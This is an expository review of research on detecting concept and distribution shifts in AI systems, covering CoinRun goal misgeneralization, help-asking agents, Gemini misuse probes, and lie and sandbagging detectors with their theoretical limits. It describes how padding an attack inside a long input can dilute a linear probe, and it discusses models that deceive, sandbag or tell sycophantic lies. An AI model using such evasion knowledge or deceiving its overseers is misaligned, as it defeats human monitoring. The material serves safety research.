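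Checking how much human judgements differ doesn't depend on a list, but it misses the surgery patient. Almost everyone knows she is alive, so the case looks settled, even though the system can't determine from the old records which definition to use. This is a serious omission, because asking a person works best when people readily agree on the answer. The method also flags the badly scanned chart, where people disagree about the facts rather than the concept of death.

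Better questions would fix part of this. The tester could give everyone the facts in plain words and ask whether the patient is dead and whether the old records settle the matter. Most people would presumably say that the surgery patient is alive but that the records don't settle it. The tester should also compare the answers with those for ordinary cases, because people disagree about some moral questions without any shift. None of this helps with the repairable brain, because nobody yet has a reason to doubt that case.

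Later revision does pick out the repairable brain, but only after the technology has arrived, so it is better suited to backtests on historical concept change than to scoring a detector on current cases. It misses cases that people settle without changing the rule and cases that nobody reconsiders. It can also pick out too many cases, because a legislature might change the definition of death to save money, or because people's values have changed, even though the old definition gave a clear answer.

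A detector's score can depend on how the cases are labelled. A detector that flags only the surgery and ventilator patients scores perfectly against the candidate definitions. Against the spread of human judgements, it catches one of two cases and raises one false alarm. Against later revision, it catches two of three. A tester should publish the labels from each method separately and examine the cases where they differ, because averaging them would hide the disagreement about the surgery patient.

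All three methods also ignore how much the answer matters. People may split evenly over whether a photograph shows a cup or a mug, and a detector could score well on hundreds of such cases while missing the ventilator patient. The tester can reduce this problem by weighting each case by the harm of acting on the wrong reading, though people may disagree about the harm too.

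## How have detectors fared when the shift changed what the system should do?

In the hospital example, the tester had to construct labels for the unsettled cases. Testers don't have to do this for CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform video game, because its designers know which goal they meant. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and lava.

During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand wall earn the same reward, just as red and smooth earned the same points among the rubes. In the test levels, the coin is somewhere else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) showed that agents trained this way still dodge the monsters but run past the coin to the wall. The paper also describes an agent trained in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, always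 in the upper right corner. The agent kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved.

This is goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, write it as

training levels: π ≈ π(R′) ≈ π(R)

new levels: π ≈ π(R′), but π ≉ π(R),

where π is the agent's behaviour, R the intended reward, R′ some other reward, and π(R) the best behaviour for R.

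The problem is easy to fix once somebody has thought of it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of the level and then collected coins anywhere in the level. The problem is harder when nobody thinks to move the coin during training, but a detector could still help by getting the agent to ask someone.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

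Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained one agent on the ordinary levels and another, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. The expert stood in for a human supervisor. The ordinary agent then played 1,000 levels with moved coins. At every time step it could choose its own action or ask the expert to choose. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and any other outcome earned none. Asking carried no penalty, so Trinh and colleagues compared methods that asked equally often.

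They first tried five signals of uncertainty, all taken from the agent's scores for its possible actions:

- the highest probability
- the highest logit
- the probability of the action the agent actually chose
- the logit of that action
- the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the actions

The agent asked when the entropy was high or when one of the other four measures was low, with thresholds set from the training levels. For example, a threshold at the 20th percentile of the training values would make the agent ask in the least confident 20% of training steps. It asked about equally often in the new levels, and the same was true at other percentiles. So, averaged over all time steps, the agent was hardly more uncertain after the coin had moved than before.

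All five signals led to more coins than no help, with no significant difference between them. But Trinh and colleagues examined the runs and found that the agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, where the coin used to be, and rarely when it encountered the coin in the middle of a level.

They then tried an anomaly detector, Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map ordinary observations into as small a sphere as possible and scores a new observation by its distance from the centre. It barely improved on the uncertainty signals when applied to the screen image, but was clearly better when applied to the agent's internal features, taken from the penultimate layer of the agent's network.

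The most informative comparison was with an agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step, because without it every detector would have looked successful. The random agent collected significantly more coins than the agents that used uncertainty signals, and about as many as the agents that used an anomaly detector on internal features. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests do well because many of them come early in the level, before the agent has passed the coin. The anomaly detector also triggered requests throughout the level, and they found no link between those requests and the coin's appearance.

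### Did the agent represent the coin?

To estimate how much better a detector could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on the levels with moved coins, which would not be possible with an unanticipated shift. At every step, each helper chose whether to use the agent's action or the expert's. One helper took the screen image as input, and the other took only the agent's internal features. Both did far better than every other method, and better than the expert playing alone.

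They used the expert in different ways. The table shows how often each one asked.

| What the helper saw | Coin present | Coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Screen image | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

The helper that used the image asked the expert for help when the coin appeared. The helper that used the internal features tended to ask near ledges, whether or not there was a coin. This was a good strategy because many of the coins lay on ledges, which the expert knew how to land on.

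Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's internal features do not represent the coin at all. During training, the agent got the coin whenever it ran to the wall, so it had little reason to learn what a coin looks like. Li and colleagues' classifier of aeroplanes, cats and trucks had the same weakness with dogs. If Trinh and colleagues are right, no detector that reads only this agent's features or action scores could recognise that the coin has moved.

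The evidence is indirect, though, because a helper learns whatever earns points, and asking near ledges may have earned enough that it never needed to use the coin. A more direct test would be to train a small classifier to predict from the internal features whether a coin is on the screen. The ledge strategy also shows that points are a poor measure of detection, since a helper that apparently ignored the coin was one of the two highest scorers in the experiment.

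### A rule based on elapsed time

In his research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Benjamin Plaut of UC Berkeley, one of Trinh's co-authors, describes a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026). After a request, the expert now stays in charge for the rest of the level. The random control also changed, and now decides once, at the start of each level, whether to hand over.

The two best methods were simple. One used the highest action probability, which had performed worse than random requests in 2024. The other, which Plaut calls "Heuristic", makes a request with a fixed probability at every step, much like the 2024 random control. More sophisticated OOD methods, including Deep SVDD and an ensemble, did not beat the new random control.

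The heuristic never looks at the game, but it still carries information, because the chance of a handover grows with time. If the agent asks with probability q at each step, the chance that it has asked by step t is

1 − (1 − q)^t.

With q = 0.002, for example, the agent hands over in 18% of the levels that it would finish in 100 steps, and in 86% of those where it would otherwise be stuck for 1,000 steps. Reaching the coin ends the level, so the long levels, where the agent is more likely to hand over, are mostly the ones where something has gone wrong.

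Plaut acknowledges that the rule based on elapsed time works in CoinRun because running to the wall does no harm and the expert can still walk back to the coin. He suggests a version of the game in which the agent dies if it reaches the wrong goal, where such a rule would often act too late. The hospital system has the same problem if it asks about the ventilator patient only after ending treatment.

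The change in rules may also explain why the highest action probability did better in 2026. A request for help at the wall helps more when an expert takes over for the rest of the level than when the expert supplies a single action. So a detector's rank can depend on what people do with its flags, even when the shift and the game stay the same.

Plaut thinks standard out-of-distribution (OOD) methods failed because a small yellow coin in a new place is a subtler change than those studied in the OOD literature. This fits the results for the detector that saw the whole screen, since the coin covers far fewer pixels than the background.

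### Other games and other shifts

CoinRun is only one game with one planted shift. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert and when to take it back, in 19 environments including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks. No method was consistently the best, and all performed far worse than a helper trained directly on the test tasks, as in Trinh's experiment.

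Danesh and colleagues also had to choose between candidate methods before seeing the new tasks. To do this, they trained a weaker copy of the agent on a small part of the training tasks and used the original agent as the expert. They then measured how well each candidate divided control between the two on the full set of training tasks. This identified good candidates without any example of the shift. They attribute the remaining gap to the simple type of decision rule they searched over, rather than to this selection method.

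Rehearsing with a weaker copy of the agent has two problems when the shift is unanticipated. First, it relies on information nobody would have in advance. Danesh and colleagues used the agent's score on the real test tasks to decide how much weaker to make the copy, and excluded several environments where they couldn't match that score closely enough. Second, the copy fails because it plays badly, whereas the agent in CoinRun plays well but pursues the wrong goal. A method that had learned to detect clumsy play might not flag a skilful agent running past the coin.

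### What ACE achieved, and with what

Armstrong and colleagues at Aligned AI had reported a more encouraging result in 2023. They started with a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin on the right. It got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels. Most of this was luck, since a simple program that only moved right, with some jumping, got the coin in 55.50%. The coin often lay in the program's path.

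They then used ACE, the disagreement method from the first section, to recover the intended goal:

1. Take images from the training levels, labelled by whether the agent earned a reward.
2. Explore 50 of the new levels, mostly by moving right, and save the images from the first 50 time steps of each. These images come without any rewards.
3. Use ACE to produce two candidate rewards from both sets of images. One turned out to mean "reach the right-hand end" and the other "get the coin".
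4. Show a person an image that scores highly under each candidate, and ask which is correct.
5. Train the agent for another 100,000 time steps in the new levels, with the chosen candidate as its reward.

A "prudent" version skips the question and trains the agent to maximise the average of the two candidates.

| Agent | New levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that moves right | 55.50% |
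| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, candidate chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The ACE agent beat the simple program by 16.2 points, compared with 3.6 for the standard agent. The ACE agent's behaviour suggests that it was pursuing the coin. In one level, the standard agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent turned back. The ACE agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and it is unclear from the results whether this was due to poor play or a poorly learned reward.

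ACE had several advantages over the detectors that Trinh and colleagues tested. It built its candidates from screen images, so it did not need the original agent's features to include the coin. It also had images from 2,500 time steps in the new levels, further practice on those levels, and a person to choose the goal. Its designers knew that the setting had changed and, as with HappyFaces, that there were two goals to find.

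Outsiders could not repeat the 2023 paper's experiment either, because the paper treats ACE as proprietary, though Daniels and colleagues described a method of that name in 2025. The CoinRun result shows that unlabelled data from a new setting, plus one answer from a person, can be enough to recover a goal that training left open. It does not show whether ACE would have detected the change by itself.

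### Letting language models quit

Researchers can train an expert for CoinRun, but there is no obvious way to train one for the open-ended tasks people give language models. Plaut therefore describes an experiment by Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) in which models could quit instead of asking for help. Twelve models attempted 144 tasks that required tools, and another language model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

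Telling the models that they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. A more detailed instruction, to quit if they could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely, raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

This approach is attractive for unanticipated shifts because it needs no examples of them. But the experiment had no control in which the models received a safety warning without the option to quit, so the warning itself may account for some of the gain. The average scores also don't show whether the models quit in the right tasks. A random control like Trinh's, adapted here to quit equally often but in tasks chosen at random, would help show this.

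### Harmful requests to Gemini

Most detectors for language models look for something specific, such as a harmful request or a lie. They are relevant to splintering because each has learned a value concept from examples. Many are probes, which are small classifiers that classify text using a model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes the text).

Google DeepMind has tested probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained them mainly on short requests and some longer conversations. The tests also included very long inputs, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and attacks generated by automated red-teaming, none of which were in the training data. Earlier types of probe generalised poorly to the long inputs.

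The simplest of these, a linear probe, shows how length alone can hide an attack. It gives each token, or piece of text, a score and takes the average:

score = (1/n) Σ w·x_j,

where x_j holds the activations for token j, w is a learned list of weights and n is the number of tokens. Suppose that 20 tokens of an attack score 5 each, harmless tokens score −1, and the probe flags any average above 0 (the numbers are invented). In a request of 100 tokens the average is 0.2, so the probe flags it. If someone places the same 20 tokens in a document of 10,000, the average drops to −0.99 and the attack gets through.

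Kramár and colleagues designed probes that instead use the highest-scoring token, or the highest average score over a short window of tokens. These worked much better on long inputs, and the best were about as accurate as a full Gemini model reading each request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of requests where a probe was least certain reduced the errors further, though the error bars were wide. Google has since deployed probes of this kind.

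This detector kept working on a kind of data it had not seen in training because its designers knew about the long inputs, measured the probe's failure on them and changed it to handle them. Jailbreaks and long conversations remained partly unsolved, and the new methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the defence. Broad generalisation required more varied training data as well as a better probe.

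Long inputs are also an easier test than a splintered concept, because placing an attack in the middle of a long document doesn't change what "harmful" means.

### New kinds of lie

The concept of a lie can itself break down. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained lie detectors for four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, using data from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies. In the training data, a user asks whether a statement is true, and the model has hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right.

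These examples fit at least two concepts, "the model is saying something it takes to be false" and "the model has been told to lie". Goyal and colleagues then applied the same probes, without retraining, to three other kinds of lie:

- A user states a harmful purpose, and the model denies knowing the answer.
- The model gives a different answer under pressure of this kind from the one it gives under neutral conditions.
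- The model claims the opposite of what it has established about itself.

The probes with the most data and the fullest access to the model had an average AUROC of 0.99 on new statements with the familiar kind of lie, and 0.67 on the new kinds of lie. On Llama, the drop ranged from 0.49 for wrong answers under pressure, which left the probe at chance, to 0.18 for the model's false claims about itself. The hidden instructions in that last setting can also tell the model to lie, which suggests that the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction.

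At the levels of access that included activations, performance on new kinds of lie held steady up to about 560 training examples and then declined, while performance on the familiar kind kept rising. The average loss was small, between 0.015 and 0.028, and there were exceptions, such as wrong answers under pressure on Qwen. But a developer who tested only on familiar lies would have kept adding data. Making the probe 25 times larger improved performance by 0.023 on familiar lies and 0.030 on new ones.

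Giving the probes more information about the model did not always help either. For wrong answers under pressure, they did best with just the text and a summary of the probabilities the model had assigned to its words. Adding the model's activations made them slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest this is because the summary has too little detail for a probe to learn the peculiarities of one kind of lie.

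### Shortcuts that look like transfer

*Rift* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.0 for lie-detection probes trained on lies about one field, such as geography, and tested on another, such as science. But all the lies came from prompts that began with an invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt template. Testing on a new topic with the same template would not reveal this.

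Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, used a control to find a shortcut of this kind. They tested detectors of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, using only the text the model wrote. The detector caught 89% of deceptive texts when the honest texts came from a different model, but 2% when both came from the same model. It had learned to tell which model wrote the text, and could even separate two sets of honest answers written by different models. The difference between models served as a shortcut, like the different sheen of the rube supplier's objects.

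Some detectors score well without relying on a shortcut. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B for several kinds of truth and honesty, and all of them scored above 0.95 on their training data. Probes for any of five types of truth also worked well on the other four and on some earlier honesty benchmarks. They failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, and on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lies. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth, so it mostly ranked true and false statements the wrong way round.

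A single probe trained on all the types of lie did well on each. Llama evidently has an internal direction that separates truth from falsehood across all these settings, but probes trained on one type don't necessarily find it. This supports training on varied data, though it doesn't show how the combined probe would do on a type of lie it wasn't trained on.

The same paper found that probes transferred better between sycophancy and the five types of truth on base models than on chat models, which have had further training to act as assistants. So retraining the monitored model can change how far a detector generalises, even if the lies stay the same, and a test result for one version of the model may not hold for the next.

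### When the information is there

The CoinRun agent's features apparently did not represent the coin, whereas language models often do represent the useful information, and the difficulty is finding it without examples of the new shift. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception by a small Llama model and tested it on three other datasets. In two, the model works as a trader and may conceal insider trading, either in a report or when asked to confirm what it did. The third contains sandbagging.

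The probe's AUROC was 0.874 on the confirmations, 0.706 on the reports and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained directly on each of the three datasets scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the activations contained enough information to tell the deceptive replies from the honest ones.

To find out what had gone wrong, Yoo and Skapars broke the activations down into principal components, the directions in which the role-play data varied most. They searched the top 100 for a small set that would let a probe trained only on role-play do well on the new data, and found that sets of 8 to 15 were enough. Choosing these sets required labels from the new data, so the method cannot be used for unanticipated shifts.

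They then tried to choose the directions without those labels. For each direction, they gave a language model the role-play examples at the two extremes and asked it to describe the contrast and rate how well it would generalise. Nineteen directions received the top rating in two separate runs.

| New data | All activations | Directions chosen from descriptions | Directions chosen with labels from the new data |
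|---|---|---|---|
| Insider-trading reports | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The descriptions recovered 78% of the possible gain on the reports and 25% on sandbagging, which differs most from the role-play data. On both datasets, keeping the 19 directions with the most variance did much worse than using the descriptions.

This is one of the more promising results for unanticipated shifts because the method, unlike Li and colleagues', used no data from the new setting. But the evidence comes from one model, one layer and one training set. The method also relies on a language model to identify which contrasts are general, and this step may fail in the same unfamiliar situations as the detector.

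### Who decides what counts as deception?

All these scores depend on the lies having been labelled correctly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. When people deceive strategically, they usually say something false, know that it is false and intend to mislead. In language models these features can occur separately, so the concept of deception has itself splintered.

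One difficulty is telling strategic deception from reflex. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators without any idea of what they believe. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice may simply be responding to the name. To distinguish the two, a researcher has to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour changes with what the victim believes.

Role-play also makes it unclear whether a false statement should count as a lie. In one benchmark, a prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing its own rigid posture before assuring the President that all was well. This would count as a lie under the benchmark's rules, although the model seems to have treated the prompt as a request for fiction. The insider-trading scenarios that Yoo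 and Skapars used have the same problem, because the prompt tells the model to play a trading bot.

A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. In the secret-service benchmark, by contrast, a simple request to stop role-playing was almost always enough. If Gemini has in some sense accepted that it is Qwen, its claim to be Qwen is false but not a lie.

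Labels of this kind affect how we should read a low transfer score. In an early version of the pressure test in Liars' Bench, the user says that a correct answer will help build a bioweapon and asks for just a letter. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose. A lie detector that does not flag such a reply might be right. Liars' Bench has since revised the test, so this may not explain the results of Goyal and colleagues. Still, a score near chance can reflect a disagreement about the concept as well as a weak detector.

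Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. One is for a detector to look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. This is easier to study, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. Such a detector would also miss some kinds of deception because, as Anthropic points out on its alignment blog, a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. Another option is to base the labels on the model's written reasoning, where current models often state their intention to deceive. But this labels deception as honest whenever the reasoning doesn't mention it, so a detector that merely recognises deceptive words in the reasoning would get a perfect score.

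Smith and colleagues accept that detectors trained on simple lies may generalise to strategic ones, but argue that nobody could currently confirm it. They say people need some evidence that a detector works before they halt a deployment because of its flags.

More work on the existing tests will not settle this. According to EleutherAI, which took part, 19 teams competed in July 2026 to build the best lie detector, with a leaderboard inspired by Liars' Bench. Such a competition can produce better detectors, but it also turns the benchmark's kinds of lie into known shifts that teams can tune for.

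Better labels are possible, at least for some models. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, UK AI Security Institute) found that many models trained to lie for research purposes don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes earlier results with them, good or bad, hard to interpret. The team built 13 new models and used their written reasoning to check their hidden beliefs. Detectors that read activations or word probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. The check works only for models that write their beliefs down in their reasoning, so it can't show how a detector would do on models that don't.

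## Can any test certify a detector against every shift?

No test can certify a detector against every shift. Two short arguments show this for detectors of any design, and published theorems show that it holds even for detectors built with unlimited training data or perfect knowledge of ordinary inputs. Other theorems offer guarantees, but each assumes something about the shift.

### Two limits

Let F be the set of inputs that a detector flags. If ordinary inputs follow a distribution P, the detector flags a share P(F) of them, say 5%. Suppose the right verdicts change while the inputs keep the same distribution. The detector still flags 5% of inputs, because P(F) doesn't depend on the verdicts. This happens when the rubes' supplier switches from palladium to vanadium and the sorter has only a camera. It would also happen if a legislature redefined death while hospitals went on admitting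 the same kinds of patients.

Giving the monitor a whole batch of inputs doesn't help, because a thousand independent draws from P have the same distribution before and after the change. To detect the change, the monitor needs other information, such as a customer's complaint or an assay of the metal.

In the other argument, the inputs change. Every useful detector accepts some inputs, and the monitored system will usually get a few of those wrong. Suppose a detector accepts 9,500 of 10,000 ordinary objects and the sorter misjudges 20 of the 9,500. If a new supplier sends only objects identical to those 20, the sorter is wrong every time and the detector flags nothing. The detector would also miss a shift to accepted objects on which the concept is unsettled. A detector can rule out such failures only if it flags everything, or if the system is right about everything the detector accepts.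 A monitor that stores past inputs might also catch the supplier's shift by detecting that the same 20 objects keep arriving.

These arguments show that undetectable shifts exist, but not that they are common. The shifts a detector misses might rarely occur in practice, but a test on known shifts can't establish that.

### Perfect knowledge of ordinary inputs

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that a detector can fail on some shifts even if it knows exactly how ordinary inputs are distributed. Their result covers any detector that reduces each input to a score. Their main assumption is that different inputs can share a score, over some range of scores that ordinary inputs reach. Some shifted distribution then always produces exactly the same distribution of scores as the ordinary inputs.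 Whatever the threshold, the detector flags shifted and ordinary inputs equally often, and its AUROC is 0.5.

They illustrate this with two unrelated features, x₁ and x₂, each following a standard normal distribution. The detector's score is the logarithm of the true probability density,

log p(x) = −log(2π) − (x₁² + x₂²)/2,

which depends only on the distance from the centre. Now flip the sign of x₂ whenever the two features have opposite signs. The point (3, −4) becomes (3, 4), which is still at distance 5 and has the same score. After the shift, two features that used to be unrelated always have the same sign, and the detector's scores are distributed exactly as before.

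A score based on the product of the two features would easily catch this shift but would miss others. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* extends the proof to show that two different shifts can both produce scores that match the ordinary ones, and therefore match each other.

A poor model of the ordinary inputs can even detect outliers better than a perfect one, as in Li and colleagues' one-dimensional example. Zhang and colleagues also found this with images, where a detector based on the true density had an AUROC of 0.96 and one based on a partly trained imitation had 0.98.

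Real detectors also have to estimate the distribution, often with a deep generative model, which learns to produce new images like those in its training set. Such models can fail badly as detectors. For example, models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles give higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs. Some researchers concluded that house numbers are in fact probable under the distribution of those photographs, and proposed checking whether an image is typical rather than probable. Zhang and colleagues blame errors in the models, because nobody would expect to find a house number in that collection, however many images they drew.

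The errors can be tiny. One of their examples has a million equally likely ordinary images and 10,000 outliers that should have probability zero. Suppose a model wrongly spreads 1% of its total probability evenly over the outliers. Each outlier then has a probability of 0.01/10,000, or one in a million, and each ordinary image has 0.99/1,000,000, which is slightly less, so the model ranks every outlier above every ordinary image. But its average log-likelihood on ordinary images, a standard measure of quality, falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8255. Better models could fix this problem, but not the problem of shared scores.

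### Power in a few directions

Monitoring whole batches of inputs can reveal changes that no single input shows. Statisticians have long used "omnibus" tests to do this. These tests check a sample against an expected distribution without specifying what kind of change to look for. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, showed that they are much less evenly sensitive to different kinds of change than they seem.

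Janssen treats each way the distribution could change as a direction, and the size of the change as a distance. Take any set of directions at right angles to one another, which roughly means changes that have nothing in common. Let a be the test's false-alarm rate and b_i the test's power in direction i, meaning the probability that it detects a change of size up to K. Then every possible test satisfies

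Σ (b_i − a)² ≤ a(1 − a)(e^(K²) − 1).

The test can therefore have high power in only a limited number of directions. With a 5% false-alarm rate and changes of size 2, the right-hand side is about 2.55. Each direction in which the test has at least 50% power contributes at least 0.45², or about 0.2, to the left-hand side, so there can be at most 12 such directions. A test designed for just one of them would have 64% power in that direction. There are infinitely many possible directions, and in all but finitely many of them the omnibus test detects the change hardly more often than it raises a false alarm.

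Janssen measures the size of a change relative to the amount of data, so the bound holds for every sample size. More data makes any given change easier to detect, but the same bound always applies to some smaller changes. It hardly limits the detection of large changes; at size 4, it would allow a power of 50% in more than two million directions. The result therefore limits the detection of subtle changes, which can also break a value concept, as with the small yellow coin in CoinRun.

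A common omnibus test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the cumulative distribution of the sample with the expected one. In theory it detects any fixed change, given enough data, but it is most sensitive to changes in the median. Janssen advises statisticians to find out which changes their tests detect best, and to choose a test based on the changes they expect to matter. For the hospital system, that would mean prioritising sensitivity to changes in combinations of heartbeat, brain activity and responsiveness over sensitivity to changes in patients' ages, but someone would have to know that these combinations matter.

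### When is detection learnable?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether a detector could succeed in the long run. They imagine an algorithm that receives more and more ordinary examples but never an outlier. OOD detection counts as learnable if the algorithm gets ever closer to the best detector that its type of model can represent, for every shift under consideration. They measure a detector by its risk,

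R_α = (1 − α)·R_in + α·R_out,

where α is the share of outliers in use, R_in the error on ordinary inputs and R_out the error on outliers. Because the algorithm can't know α in advance, learning is possible only if the lowest achievable R_α always equals (1 − α) times the lowest R_in plus α times the lowest R_out.

The vanadium rubes show how this can fail. Accepting every image reduces R_in to zero, and rejecting every image reduces R_out to zero, so the condition requires a combined risk of zero. But if half the rubes contain vanadium and look the same on camera as the rest, every possible rule has a risk of 0.5. Such overlaps can occur when any shift is allowed, and Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can then succeed with any model that can both accept and reject inputs.

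Their next theorem shows that OOD detection is still not learnable against every non-overlapping shift when the models can flag any given input, can accept an unlimited number of inputs and have a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a type of model can label in every possible way. Neural networks of a fixed size generally meet these conditions. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar results for AUROC, so a better choice of threshold wouldn't help.

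Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, made the task easier by allowing any detector and letting the amount of training data depend on the distributions. Even then, ruling out overlap between in-distribution and OOD data was not enough to make detection learnable, but several stronger assumptions were.

| What we may assume | Is detection learnable? |
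|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| Ordinary and shifted inputs never overlap | No |
| A gap of more than a known distance separates them | Yes |
| No overlap, and one of the two has a smooth density | Yes |
| No overlap, and the ordinary inputs have a density and fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) | Yes, but no fixed number of examples is enough |

Their basic method accepts an input only if no permitted shift could have produced it. If every outlier is more than a distance τ from every ordinary input, the method accepts any input within τ of a training example. The accepted region grows with the training data until it covers nearly all ordinary inputs, and it never includes an outlier.

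The assumption of a gap is reasonable for many benchmarks, such as photographs against handwritten digits. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that such gaps may explain why detectors do better in practice than we would expect from the pessimistic theorems. The assumption fits value concepts poorly, because the distance between a palladium rube and a vanadium rube can be zero in camera images. Someone could try to design a representation in which every value-relevant change is large, but would first have to know which changes are value-relevant.

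### Guarantees for systems that may abstain

The more encouraging theorems give the system some information about the new setting. In *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020), a classifier learns from labelled training examples and then receives a batch of unlabelled examples from the new setting, which an adversary may have chosen. It can abstain on any of them. Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

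1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Look for another classifier c, of the same type, that agrees with h on the training examples but often disagrees with it on the new ones.
3. Abstain wherever h and c disagree.
4. Repeat until no such c remains.

This closely resembles the disagreement detectors from the first section, but it comes with a proof. Given enough examples, it is very likely that

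(share of ordinary inputs rejected) + (share of new inputs accepted and misclassified) ≤ ε

for any chosen ε. The new inputs can follow any distribution, because the batch itself shows what is common in it. If an adversary keeps repeating one input that h gets wrong, the repetitions form a cluster on which some other classifier disagrees with h.

The guarantee also limits undetected splintering, because it holds for every concept of the permitted type and the algorithm never sees labels from the new setting. Suppose "red" and "smooth" are both of the permitted type and agree on all the training objects. Rejectron then behaves the same way whichever one the owner meant, so the error bound applies to both. On any accepted object where they disagree, the classifier is wrong under one of them, so such objects can make up at most 2ε of the new inputs (2% if ε is 1%). This bound doesn't require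 anyone to list "smooth" as a candidate or prepare a test with furred cubes.

This guarantee depends on three assumptions. First, the right answer must be a function of what the system sees, so it can't depend on the metal in the rubes. Second, that function must stay the same. Goldwasser and colleagues note that American law judges illegal images by the image alone, so their assumption holds there until the law changes, and they don't address cases in which it does. Third, the concept must belong to a known class with a finite VC dimension d. If the best concept in the class disagrees with people's labels at a rate η, no algorithm can guarantee errors and rejections below the order of √η. If human judgements are inconsistent 1% of the time, this is around 10%, ignoring constants.

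The guarantee also applies only to proportions of a large batch. The achievable ε is on the order of √(d/n), so with d = 10, reaching 1% takes about 100,000 training examples and as many new ones (again ignoring constants and logarithms). If ventilator patients make up 0.5% of a hospital's new cases, the system could misjudge all of them and still meet the 1% guarantee. When the first such patient arrived, the system would have no batch to learn from.

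The system might also abstain too often. The share of new inputs it rejects is at most the share of ordinary inputs it rejects plus the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. With ε at 1%, if a tenth of the new inputs are of an unfamiliar kind and the rest are ordinary, the system rejects at most 11% of the new inputs. If all of them are unfamiliar, it may reject everything. That could be the right response for a system that passes rejected cases to a person, but it might leave that person with all the work.

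Testable learning with distribution shift, a model from Klivans and colleagues, is coarser because the system may decline to classify a whole batch if it isn't close to the training distribution. A rube sorter built this way would send back an entire delivery instead of picking out the doubtful objects. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) cites a recent proof that the two models are equivalent, so they presumably share the difficulties with value concepts. Neither can detect a change in verdicts that leaves the inputs unchanged.

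Montasser's own theorem allows arbitrary labels. A system makes T decisions in sequence, some on ordinary inputs and some on inputs inserted by an adversary, who also chooses the labels. The system can abstain on inserted inputs without penalty, but doesn't know which ones they are. For certain types of classifier, it can keep both its needless abstentions and its errors beyond those of the best fixed rule to the order of T^(2/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 10,000 of each for a million decisions, or 1%, and the share shrinks as T grows.

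The theorem requires the system to learn the right label after every decision or, in one version, after every decision on which it didn't abstain. An input-only detector doesn't get these labels. The best fixed rule is also a weak standard of comparison when values change. If people reverse their verdict on some kind of case halfway through, any fixed rule gets half of those cases wrong, and the theorem allows the system to make as many errors as the rule.

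### Counting shifts instead of images

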